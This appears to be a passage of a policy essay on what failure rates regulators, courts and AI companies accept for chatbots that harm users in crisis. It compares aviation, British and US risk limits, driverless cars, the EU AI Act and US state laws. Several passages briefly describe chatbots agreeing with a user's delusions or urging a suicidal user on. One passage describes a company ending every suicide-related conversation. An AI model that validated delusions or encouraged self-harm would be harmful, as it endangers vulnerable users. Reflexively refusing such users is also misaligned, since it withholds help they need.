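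In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) objects to strict enterprise liability for AI on other grounds. Many people already have insurance that covers medical bills and lost income. If AI companies also had to insure their users, higher prices would make people pay twice for much of the same protection. Geistfeld argues that this extra cost could exceed the value of any added safety, leaving the people the rule is meant to protect worse off. The objection has less force for a death, since health insurance does not replace a parent or child.

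### Would a developer simply pay for its failures?

In theory, a company that had to pay for every death would take the same precautions as one liable only for negligence. The hypothetical company from the earlier example would still buy the five $50 million fixes, each of which halves the remaining deaths. It would then owe nothing under negligence law for the eight or so people who still died each year, but under strict liability it would pay their families about $81 million a year, or 81 cents per user.

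The theory fails if most deaths never lead to a successful claim. If only one family in ten recovered damages, the third fix would prevent about 32 deaths a year but save the company only $32.5 million, so the company would stop after two fixes and about 65 people a year would die instead of eight. A negligence rule has the same problem, but punitive damages can partly make up for the missing claims. Logue's scheme would block the state lawsuits in which claimants now seek punitive damages, so it would need its own penalties for companies that leave out cheap safeguards.

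A company that pays for deaths but earns nothing for preventing them also has a reason to turn away the users most likely to die. The invented company could avoid most of these payments by ending every conversation in which someone mentions suicide. That would also end the safe responses that prevent about 260 deaths a year, on the earlier assumption that one in 20,000 prevents a death.

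## What failure rates do other high-risk industries accept?

Aircraft makers, chemical companies and nuclear operators also run activities that may eventually kill someone. Their regulators have published numbers for how much risk they will accept, and either side in a chatbot case might want to use one. These numbers are hard to apply to chatbots because each has its own denominator, such as an hour of flight, a year of exposure or a lifetime.

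### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, classifies failures by how much harm they could do. A failure condition is "catastrophic" if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the plane. In a large airliner, each catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) interprets as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. For a "hazardous" condition, which could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, the limit is about one in 10 million per flight hour.

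The one in a billion dates from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and they blamed failures of the aircraft's systems for roughly a tenth of them. They reasoned that systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

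(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000.

This number thus comes from two rough estimates and a convenient assumption. It is also not binding, because it appears only in guidance. The regulation itself requires that the failure be extremely improbable, and a manufacturer may show compliance in another way. The FAA also warns that the number is not a target for the accident rate, and that meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

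The FAA's definition takes scale into account, because an extremely improbable failure is one that is not expected to happen during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the same type. Suppose a type has 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours. At one in a billion per hour, a given failure has about a 6 percent chance of ever happening. But a limit on one kind of failure is a poor guide to the total. If 100 different failures were all exactly at the limit, about six would be expected over the life of the fleet.

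A second aviation rule, that no single failure may lead to catastrophe, may be more useful for chatbots than the number. Designers need backups, and they must check that one cause can't disable both a system and its backup. Suppose a chatbot writes an unsafe response in 1 percent of crisis conversations, and an independent checker misses 1 percent of those responses. One crisis conversation in 10,000 would go wrong. But if the checker is a similar model with similar training, it may miss exactly the responses that the first model gets wrong, and the true rate could stay close to 1 percent.

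### Britain's ceiling and middle band

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risks in Britain, sets limits on risk per person per year. These limits began with nuclear power. In 1986, in his report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the risks that workers and the public should have to tolerate. HSE published them in 1988, and its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) applies the same approach to other hazards.

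| One person's risk of death per year | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable for workers |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them |
| Between those ceilings and 1 in a million | Tolerable if reduced as far as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The ceiling rests on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. HSE would rule out an activity above it, whatever the benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. A company therefore can't justify an extreme risk to a few people by pointing to the millions who benefit. Keating similarly objected to letting a technician die so that a billion people could watch football.

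In the middle band, HSE weighs benefits against costs but gives safety extra weight. The operator must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. This is stricter than the Hand formula, which would not require the invented company's sixth fix because it would cost $50 million and be worth only about $41 million. A cost 1.2 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate, so under the British test the company would probably have to pay for the sixth fix too. The seventh would cost about 2.5 times its benefit, so whether the company had to pay for it would be arguable.

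HSE describes its numbers as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. But the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable is law, and it applies even to risks below one in a million. An operator whose risk is in the bottom row of the table must still take any cheap precaution available.

The ceilings rarely matter in practice because most industries are well below them. In 1999–2000, the yearly risk of death was 1 in 21,438 for British construction workers and 1 in 388,565 for workers in services. HSE sometimes acts on much smaller risks if they fall unfairly on particular people. Gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in the late 1990s, which is below even the lowest threshold. But some landlords were endangering their tenants, many of them young, by skipping simple safety checks. HSE concluded that such concerns outweighed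 the low average risk and took enforcement action.

### Cancer risks in US environmental law

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually measures risk over a lifetime. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) set out a policy for industrial emissions of benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. A federal appeals court had told the agency in 1987 to first decide what risk was acceptable, considering only health. EPA then had to add an ample margin of safety, and could consider cost at that stage.

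For the first step, EPA set a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person, someone who breathes the highest concentration near a plant all day for 70 years. For the second, it aimed to keep as many people as possible below a risk of 1 in a million. Congress later wrote this framework into the Clean Air Act, but the 1 in 10,000 limit is presumptive, so EPA can depart from it. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Coke Oven Batteries* (2005) accepted a maximum risk of 2 in 10,000, partly because fewer than ten people faced a risk above 1 in 10,000 and the ovens would cause only about one cancer every 25 years.

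EPA decided that a low individual risk from pollution may still be unacceptable if enough people are exposed to it, but it rejected a fixed limit of one cancer case a year as too crude. Of these regulators, EPA comes closest to addressing the problem of a chatbot with 100 million users.

The same range appears in the rules for cleaning up contaminated land. The federal regulation *Remedial investigation/feasibility study and selection of remedy*, published in the eCFR, generally accepts exposure to a carcinogen if the lifetime cancer risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Officials start from 1 in a million when no other standard is adequate. The regulation is binding, but according to EPA guidance the upper boundary "is not a discrete line," and officials can justify a risk near 1 in 10,000 based on conditions at the site.

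Compared with the British limits, these lifetime limits are much stricter than they look. Spread over 70 years, 1 in 10,000 is about 1.4 in a million per year, and 1 in a million is about 1 in 70 million per year. They also limit the risk of getting cancer, which is not always fatal, and use deliberately pessimistic estimates of exposure.

### What counts as a significant risk?

In the 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no level of a carcinogen is safe, so it wanted the lowest level that industry could feasibly reach. In 1980 the US Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that the new limit was invalid. No opinion had a majority, but the leading one held that a safe workplace does not have to be free of risk, and that before lowering the limit the agency had to show that existing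 exposure probably posed a significant risk.

Under the leading opinion, for example, a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be a significant risk, but a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant and act on it. The court left the agency to decide where between those odds a risk becomes significant, and said the test was not "a mathematical straitjacket".

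The risk in the first example is per drink, while the risk in the second is from regular exposure. Someone who drinks five glasses of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the lifetime risk is about 1.3 in 10,000, above the level EPA later chose as its presumptive limit. If 230 million Americans drank that much, the water would kill about 420 of them a year. The court's example of an obviously trivial risk is therefore not trivial when every drink is counted, and it is easy to make the same mistake with AI conversations.

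Industry witnesses had estimated that exposure at the existing benzene limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That is about 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. The court did not decide whether a risk of that size is significant.

The decision limits what one agency may do under one statute, and it doesn't set a threshold for negligence claims. In 1987 a court refused to extend it to drinking water, so EPA could regulate a contaminant there without first finding a significant risk (Environmental Law Reporter, 1987).

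### Chosen and imposed risks

The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out acceptable risk from the risks people already tolerate. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared deaths per hour of exposure with each activity's estimated benefits. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation, for about the same benefit.

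His method assumes that people accept whatever they tolerate, but they may not know about a risk, or may have no way to avoid it. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people directly and found that many wanted existing risks to be lower. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) also shows that choice is only part of the explanation. People worry more about a hazard if it is unfamiliar or if they dread it, for example because they can't control it or it could kill many people at once. Experts' risk ratings follow expected deaths much more closely.

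HSE's ceilings make a milder version of Starr's distinction by allowing workers to face ten times the risk that others may impose on the public. People also accept a high risk from driving, a familiar activity they feel they control. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or roughly 115 per million, which is above HSE's ceiling for a risk imposed on the public.

Nobody has to use a chatbot, but some users don't know about the risk or can't judge it, and a person attacked by a deluded user didn't choose to take the risk. If courts or regulators borrowed HSE's limits, they should therefore usually choose the stricter one, which applies to the public.

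### The invented chatbot against the British limits

The hypothetical chatbot causes 260 deaths a year among 100 million users. Whether that is acceptable under HSE's guidelines depends on who is assumed to bear the risk.

| Who bears the risk | Risk of death per person per year | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who has one average conversation a year | 5 per billion | Broadly acceptable |
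| All 100 million users equally | 2.6 per million | Middle band |
| 5.2 million people who have one crisis conversation each | 50 per million | Middle band |
| The same 100,000 people, in crisis every week | 2.6 per thousand | Unacceptable, even for workers |

The average user has 520 conversations a year, so at five deaths per billion conversations their yearly risk is 2.6 per million, which is above the one in a million line. The company would naturally quote the first row, where the risk is 200 times below that line, but that figure applies only to a person who has one conversation a year. The average user's risk is tolerable only if the company has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it, and a company that has not paid for the first $50 million fix clearly has not met that condition.

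In the last row the risk is 26 times the public ceiling, although the chatbot, its failure rate and the number of deaths are the same. HSE would not let the benefits to other users justify that risk. The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the 100,000 crisis conversations each week come from new people or the same ones. The real pattern is probably somewhere between the two, and the company could find out by counting how many different users have a crisis conversation in a year.

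The five fixes that pass the Hand formula would reduce the deaths to about eight a year. Even if all the remaining deaths were among the same 100,000 people, their risk would be about 81 per million a year, just below the public ceiling.

The average user's risk looks worse against American environmental limits. Over 70 years, 2.6 per million per year adds up to about 1.8 in 10,000, almost twice EPA's presumptive limit for the most exposed person. If a conversation lasts ten minutes, the chatbot causes about 3 deaths per 100 million hours of use. That is 30 times aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour for a catastrophic failure, but below its limit of one in 10 million for a hazardous failure, which is the closer match for an event that kills one person.

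A ceiling on deaths caused has a serious drawback here because it ignores deaths prevented. Under the earlier assumptions, the service prevents about as many deaths as it causes, so exceeding the ceiling is a better reason to improve how it handles crisis conversations than to shut it down. A risk below the lowest threshold doesn't end a company's duties either, since the Ninth Circuit required a warning for a polio vaccine whose risk was below one in a million per dose.

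### Automated driving

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for chatbots. Their software operates among the public and makes decisions that nobody can list in advance, and an update can change the behaviour of a whole fleet overnight. Driverless cars also show how long it takes to prove that a system rarely causes deaths.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, put the US death rate from driving at about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To measure the fleet's own death rate to within 20 percent, they would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

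A popular chatbot's many conversations give its developer far more experience to draw on than a car company has, but the developer usually can't see whether anybody died. A car company will normally hear about a fatal crash.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has partly addressed the problem by counting injuries, which are more common than deaths. A 2025 study by company researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, though the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 40 to 99 percent. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90 percent over the 127 million miles its cars had driven by September 2025.

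This is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. It can't show much about deaths, because average drivers would cause only about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles. Critics point out that Waymo did the analysis itself, and that the result depends on how researchers correct for minor crashes that human drivers never report. The human average includes drivers who are drunk or texting, and older cars with fewer safety features. The miles also combine many versions of the software, so a good record for past versions does not guarantee that the next one will be as safe.

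A fleet of self-driving cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still make a mistake that few careful drivers would make. In 2025 a school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, and Waymo issued a recall to fix the software.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers, whom an average of all drivers would include. It governs which vehicles may go on the road. Compensation after a crash is covered by an earlier statute, from 2018, which generally requires the insurer of an automated vehicle to compensate people injured in a crash that the vehicle causes while driving itself. They do not have to prove that the vehicle was less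 safe than a human driver.

Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over some distance and a driverless fleet injures 20. If a careful driver would have avoided five of those 20 injuries, the 80 fewer injuries are a good reason to allow the fleet on the road, but they don't excuse those five. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, have argued that the law should judge a computer driver's conduct in a particular crash by the standard it applies to a human driver. In a product claim, a court instead compares the car with the same car with a better design. Neither comparison depends on whether the fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do on average.

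### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury made a decision of this kind in August 2025, in a case about a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend.

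Autopilot requires a driver to stay alert, and McGee had been careless. The jury found him 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Marquette University Law School (2025) reports that Tesla was ordered to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

The victims argued that Tesla had left out particular safeguards, and they did not have to prove that cars with Autopilot crash more often than other cars. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, lists three safeguards: software to stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Before the trial, the judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find the design defective because drivers could turn on Autopilot where it was not designed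 to work (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*).

The Chamber, a business federation, replies that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the system. It also argues that the missing features were not standard in the industry, and that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane could cause crashes by stopping when there is no danger. Tesla told the trial court that the verdict would "chill innovation" and harm road safety, according to Fortune (2025).

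The point about false braking belongs in a risk-utility test because it concerns the safeguard's own drawbacks. The wider argument about road safety is weaker. Even if Autopilot prevents many crashes, restricting it to suitable roads might have kept most of that benefit and also prevented this crash. The Chamber's best argument may be about causation, because a safeguard would not have saved anyone if McGee would have overridden it. The jury rejected that argument, and in February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer.

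The verdict also shows why it matters who the victim is. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). If McGee had sued for his own injuries and the jury had found him 67 percent responsible, he would have recovered nothing in most states, because their laws bar claimants who are mostly to blame for their own injuries. If state law lets a jury assign blame to a user who took his own life, a chatbot company could use this defense against his family, but not against the family of a stranger whom a user killed.

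## What failure rates do AI laws and AI companies accept?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California or New York sets a maximum failure rate for chatbots, whereas aviation engineers work to a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The AI laws use phrases such as "acceptable" risk and "reasonable efforts", and chatbot developers usually make the first decision about what those phrases mean.

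| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty | Who judges what is acceptable | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Makers of AI for listed uses, such as hiring | Reduce risks until the rest is acceptable | The maker, then regulators | Fines |
| EU code for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | Makers of the most advanced models | Set risk criteria in advance and release only if the model meets them | The maker, which must justify its criteria to the EU's AI Office | Fines for breaching the AI Act itself |
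| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Provide the safety people are entitled to expect | Courts | Compensation |
| California's SB 53 | The largest AI developers | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content | Courts | Injunctions, and damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
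| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The largest AI developers | Publish and follow a safety plan, and report incidents | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| New York's AI companion law | Operators of AI companions | Make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal users | The attorney general and courts | Up to $15,000 a day |

### "Acceptable" risk in the EU AI Act

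The AI Act reserves its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible. The risk that remains, called the residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The text does not specify who makes this judgment. In practice the provider decides first, because it runs the risk assessment, and a regulator may later disagree.

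The Act comes closest to setting a failure rate when it requires providers to test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. The provider chooses the threshold but must do so before testing, so it can't adjust the threshold to fit the results. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Its instructions to business customers must state how accurate the system is and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. Relying on an average that hides a 1 percent failure rate among people in crisis would fit badly with these duties.

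Most chatbots, however, are outside the high-risk rules. The Act's list covers uses such as exams, credit scoring, policing and sorting emergency calls, but not general conversation. Software that detects despair in a user's typed messages does not count as "emotion recognition" either, because the Act limits that term to systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces. But a chatbot sold as a medical device could be high-risk.

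Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 also delayed the rules, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A private company's system already on the market by then will have to comply only if its design changes significantly.

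### The EU code for advanced models

The models behind popular chatbots fall under the EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI, which have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

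A provider can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, the provider defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on the model's capabilities. It adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards, and explains why a model that meets its criteria is acceptably safe. If a model does not meet the criteria, the provider must hold it back, restrict it or withdraw it until it does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose how much risk to accept but cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release, because they must set the criteria in advance.

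It is unclear whether the code covers suicides among chatbot users. It always covers four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation refers to the strategic manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, which does not fit the case of a chatbot agreeing with one man's delusions well. But providers must also look for other risks, and the code gives risks to public mental health as an example. It also treats a model's number of users as a possible source of risk.

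A provider could reply that a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, and that much weaker models also give dangerous answers about suicide. The Commission could answer that people confide for months only in a chatbot good enough to hold their attention. Both arguments are reasonable. If a provider accepted the first, the code would not require it to set any limit for this risk.

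The code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on tests of relevant capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Such tests would reveal little about a model that is no more capable than its predecessor but more likely to agree with its users. The code therefore also requires that the provider know of no change in the model's tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. A provider that never measured how its models respond to people in crisis might meet that condition too easily.

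### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It defines software as a product, whether or not users pay for it. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological injury. A claimant must prove that a defect caused an injury, but does not have to prove carelessness.

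A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses and the specific needs of the intended users. For a chatbot designed for lonely teenagers, the relevant failure rate would therefore be the rate among lonely teenagers. A claimant can't establish a defect merely by showing that a better product exists.

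The rules of proof may matter more than this definition. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the injury during foreseeable use. If a chatbot urged a suicidal user to go ahead, a court might well call that an obvious malfunction, even if it rarely happened. If the claimant establishes a defect and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. The company can try to rebut both presumptions.

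These presumptions would help families who could not otherwise prove causation, including some whose relatives would have died anyway. In the invented example, 416 people die each year after an unsafe response, and 156 of them would have died anyway. An American court would expect each family to show that its relative was probably not among the 156. Under the directive, the company might have to show which deaths it did not cause, and it often could not.

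A company can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence would mainly help with kinds of failure that nobody had imagined, rather than those the company could have forecast. The company can also argue that a chatbot's answers are information, which is not a product under the directive's preamble. That argument resembles the American dispute over design and speech, and European courts will have to decide how far it applies.

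Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. A chatbot whose developer replaces the model every few months will probably soon come under the new rules.

EU countries also have to write the directive into national law. By August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Five countries, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. A family can't normally sue a company under a directive that its government has not yet adopted, so for a while the same failure may have different consequences in different countries. Finland will also keep its long-standing rule that companies are liable even for defects no one could have known about.

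### State and federal rules in the United States

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk by the amount of harm, not by a failure rate. It is a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

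The invented chatbot's 260 deaths a year would not count as a catastrophe under this definition, because they happen one at a time, although they total more than five times the law's threshold. The law addresses cases such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have decided what was unreasonable. The version that the governor agreed to sign in December 2025 dropped this ban and follows California's law more closely.

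California and New York both require operators of companion chatbots to have safeguards for suicidal users. California's SB 243 forbids an operator to let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal users and respond to them. Because these laws require operators to have a safeguard, one bad answer would not necessarily break either law. Neither sets a maximum failure rate, so a safeguard that fails in 1 percent of crisis conversations might satisfy both. It is arguable whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a companion chatbot.

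From July 2027, California operators must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That figure will be of little use without the number of users who needed one. A chatbot that made 50,000 referrals may have referred nearly everyone who needed help, or only half of them. A more useful report would estimate how many users expressed suicidal thoughts and did not get a safe response.

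The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating illness. In November 2025 it asked its outside advisers what evidence and monitoring it should require for mental health devices that use generative AI. It had not authorised any such device by then, and it did not propose a maximum failure rate. A general-purpose chatbot normally falls outside FDA regulation if its maker does not claim that it treats illness, even if a million people in crisis use it every week.

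Some federal politicians want to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to ask officials to draft a federal law that would replace many of them, though not those protecting children. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. Depending on its wording, a federal law could also block ordinary negligence claims. Losing those claims would matter far more to injured users than losing SB 53.

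### What the companies promise

AI companies' safety frameworks also focus on catastrophes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company classifies models by whether they have reached "High" or "Critical" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and its leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough. These thresholds mostly describe what a model could help someone do, and experts have to judge whether a model has reached them.

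Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is likewise organised around capabilities and safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote it, giving up an earlier commitment to hold back more capable models until adequate safeguards were in place. It now relies more on published safety goals and regular reports on risk. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that any developer can adapt, draws mainly on the EU code and includes a section on deciding whether risks are acceptable. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

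AI companies publish scores on mental health tests, but not the scores a model needs to be released. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests, but it did not say what score would block a release. In August 2026, it released a GPT-5.6 model that had done worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI may have been right to rely on its trial with real users, which showed no decline, but it made that decision by judgement rather than by a fixed limit.

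The main improvement in 2026 was that OpenAI began publishing forecasts of failure rates in real conversations. For example, it expected 0.02 percent of replies to break its mental health policy. Outsiders can now check whether the rate rises from one model to the next, but without a stated limit, nobody can say whether 0.02 percent is acceptable.

### Should there be a number?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether companies should state how much risk they will accept. It distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A company that releases a model always accepts some risk, such as a 0.01 percent increase in the chance that a terrorist obtains a biological weapon. If the company doesn't write down how much risk it will accept, it can later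 persuade itself that whatever risk it took was acceptable.

A numerical limit on risk could also help a company spend its safety budget consistently and bring its decisions closer to what society wants. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a limit has a reason to produce low ones. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty.

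Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. A company would first decide how much harm is tolerable, then work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep it below that level. It would rely mainly on those capabilities and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but would also consider the risk threshold. American nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds similarly, to work out which safety measures are adequate.

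The same method would work for the invented chatbot, with a limit on the rate of unsafe responses instead of on a capability. Suppose a regulator decided that the chatbot may cause no more than 26 deaths a year. If one unsafe response in 200 causes a death, the chatbot may give up to 5,200 unsafe responses a year, or 0.1 percent of its crisis conversations. The company can measure that rate, although it can't measure deaths.

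The acceptable failure rate depends almost entirely on a guess that one unsafe response in 200 causes a death. If one in 20 does, the rate can be no higher than 0.01 percent, but if one in 20,000 does, it can be as high as 10 percent. A limit of 26 deaths would therefore allow failure rates that differ by a factor of a thousand, depending on the guess.

This is a good reason not to treat such a number as proof that a chatbot is safe, but a weaker reason to have no number at all. A regulator could set the limit on unsafe responses directly and revise it as evidence about deaths improves. Juries already make rougher estimates, without writing them down, when they value a life or decide whether a precaution was worth its cost.

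### Five ways to set a limit

The choice of standard matters as much as the data. The table applies five possible standards to the invented chatbot, using the failure rates assumed earlier for a trained counsellor and the best rival.

| Standard | Highest rate allowed in crisis conversations | Deaths per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ceiling: a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of 100,000 people who are in crisis every week | 0.04% | 10 |
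| No worse than a competent human | 0.5% | 130 |
| No worse than the best rival | 0.2% | 52 |
| Continuous reduction, until the next fix costs more than it is worth | 0.03% | 8 |
| Net benefit: prevent at least as many deaths as it causes | 1% | 257 |

An **absolute ceiling**, which British safety regulators use for the most serious risks, is the only one of the five that protects a minority no matter how much everyone else benefits. But it works only if the regulator measures the minority's own risk. If the crisis conversations came from 5.2 million different people, each would face half the maximum allowed risk, and the company would not have to improve anything.

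Britain's law on automated vehicles favours **comparison with a competent human**. This standard is intuitively appealing for chatbots, since few people would object to one that does at least as well as a trained counsellor. The comparison would have to be made separately for each group of users, because a chatbot could match counsellors on average by being excellent with mild distress while being terrible with a vulnerable minority, such as people with psychosis.

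If a chatbot had to be **no worse than the best rival**, every company would have to keep up whenever one improved. The EU code leans toward this standard, since it often calls for providers to use at least state-of-the-art methods. Under the Product Liability Directive, however, a better product does not by itself make the others defective. The standard again poses a danger for people in crisis, because the best rival may fail rarely only by refusing to talk to them.

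**Continuous reduction** is the British rule for risks below the ceiling, and the AI Act's duty to reduce risk as far as technically feasible is similar. Continuous reduction would require the most from the invented company, which would have to pay for all five $50 million fixes. But it helps large groups more than small ones. If a fix would prevent only one death a year, among users with a rare illness, it would cost five times the value placed on preventing that death, and the company could probably leave it out.

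Google's 2018 AI principles, quoted by Koessler and colleagues, are an example of a **net benefit** standard. Google would proceed despite a material risk of harm only if the benefits substantially outweighed it. The invented chatbot narrowly fails even the weak version in the table, because it prevents about 257 deaths a year and causes 260. It would pass easily if the benefits to the millions of ordinary users also counted. This standard is the worst for a vulnerable minority, because the people who die are not the people who benefit.

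The standards can be combined, as they are in British workplace law. Oil and gas facilities in the United States must meet stricter limits for places such as schools and hospitals, according to Koessler and colleagues. A chatbot regulator could similarly set a separate limit for minors or for conversations about suicide.

### Who should decide?

Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set them. A company that profits from releasing a system is poorly placed to decide how many other people the release may endanger.

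Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the main form of liability for advanced AI, but argues that liability alone is inadequate and in some ways perverse. Like Wagner on chemicals, he thinks the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from looking for dangers. This worries him especially with AI, because developers have most of the expertise needed to find the dangers. The missing failure rate for people in crisis is the kind of information he fears companies will avoid looking for.

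He adds that a developer can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of liability does too little to prevent one. A company that has already caused such a disaster may even take greater risks, because it will go bankrupt anyway unless a gamble pays off. This argument applies less to separate suicides, which would cost the invented company only $26 per user a year.

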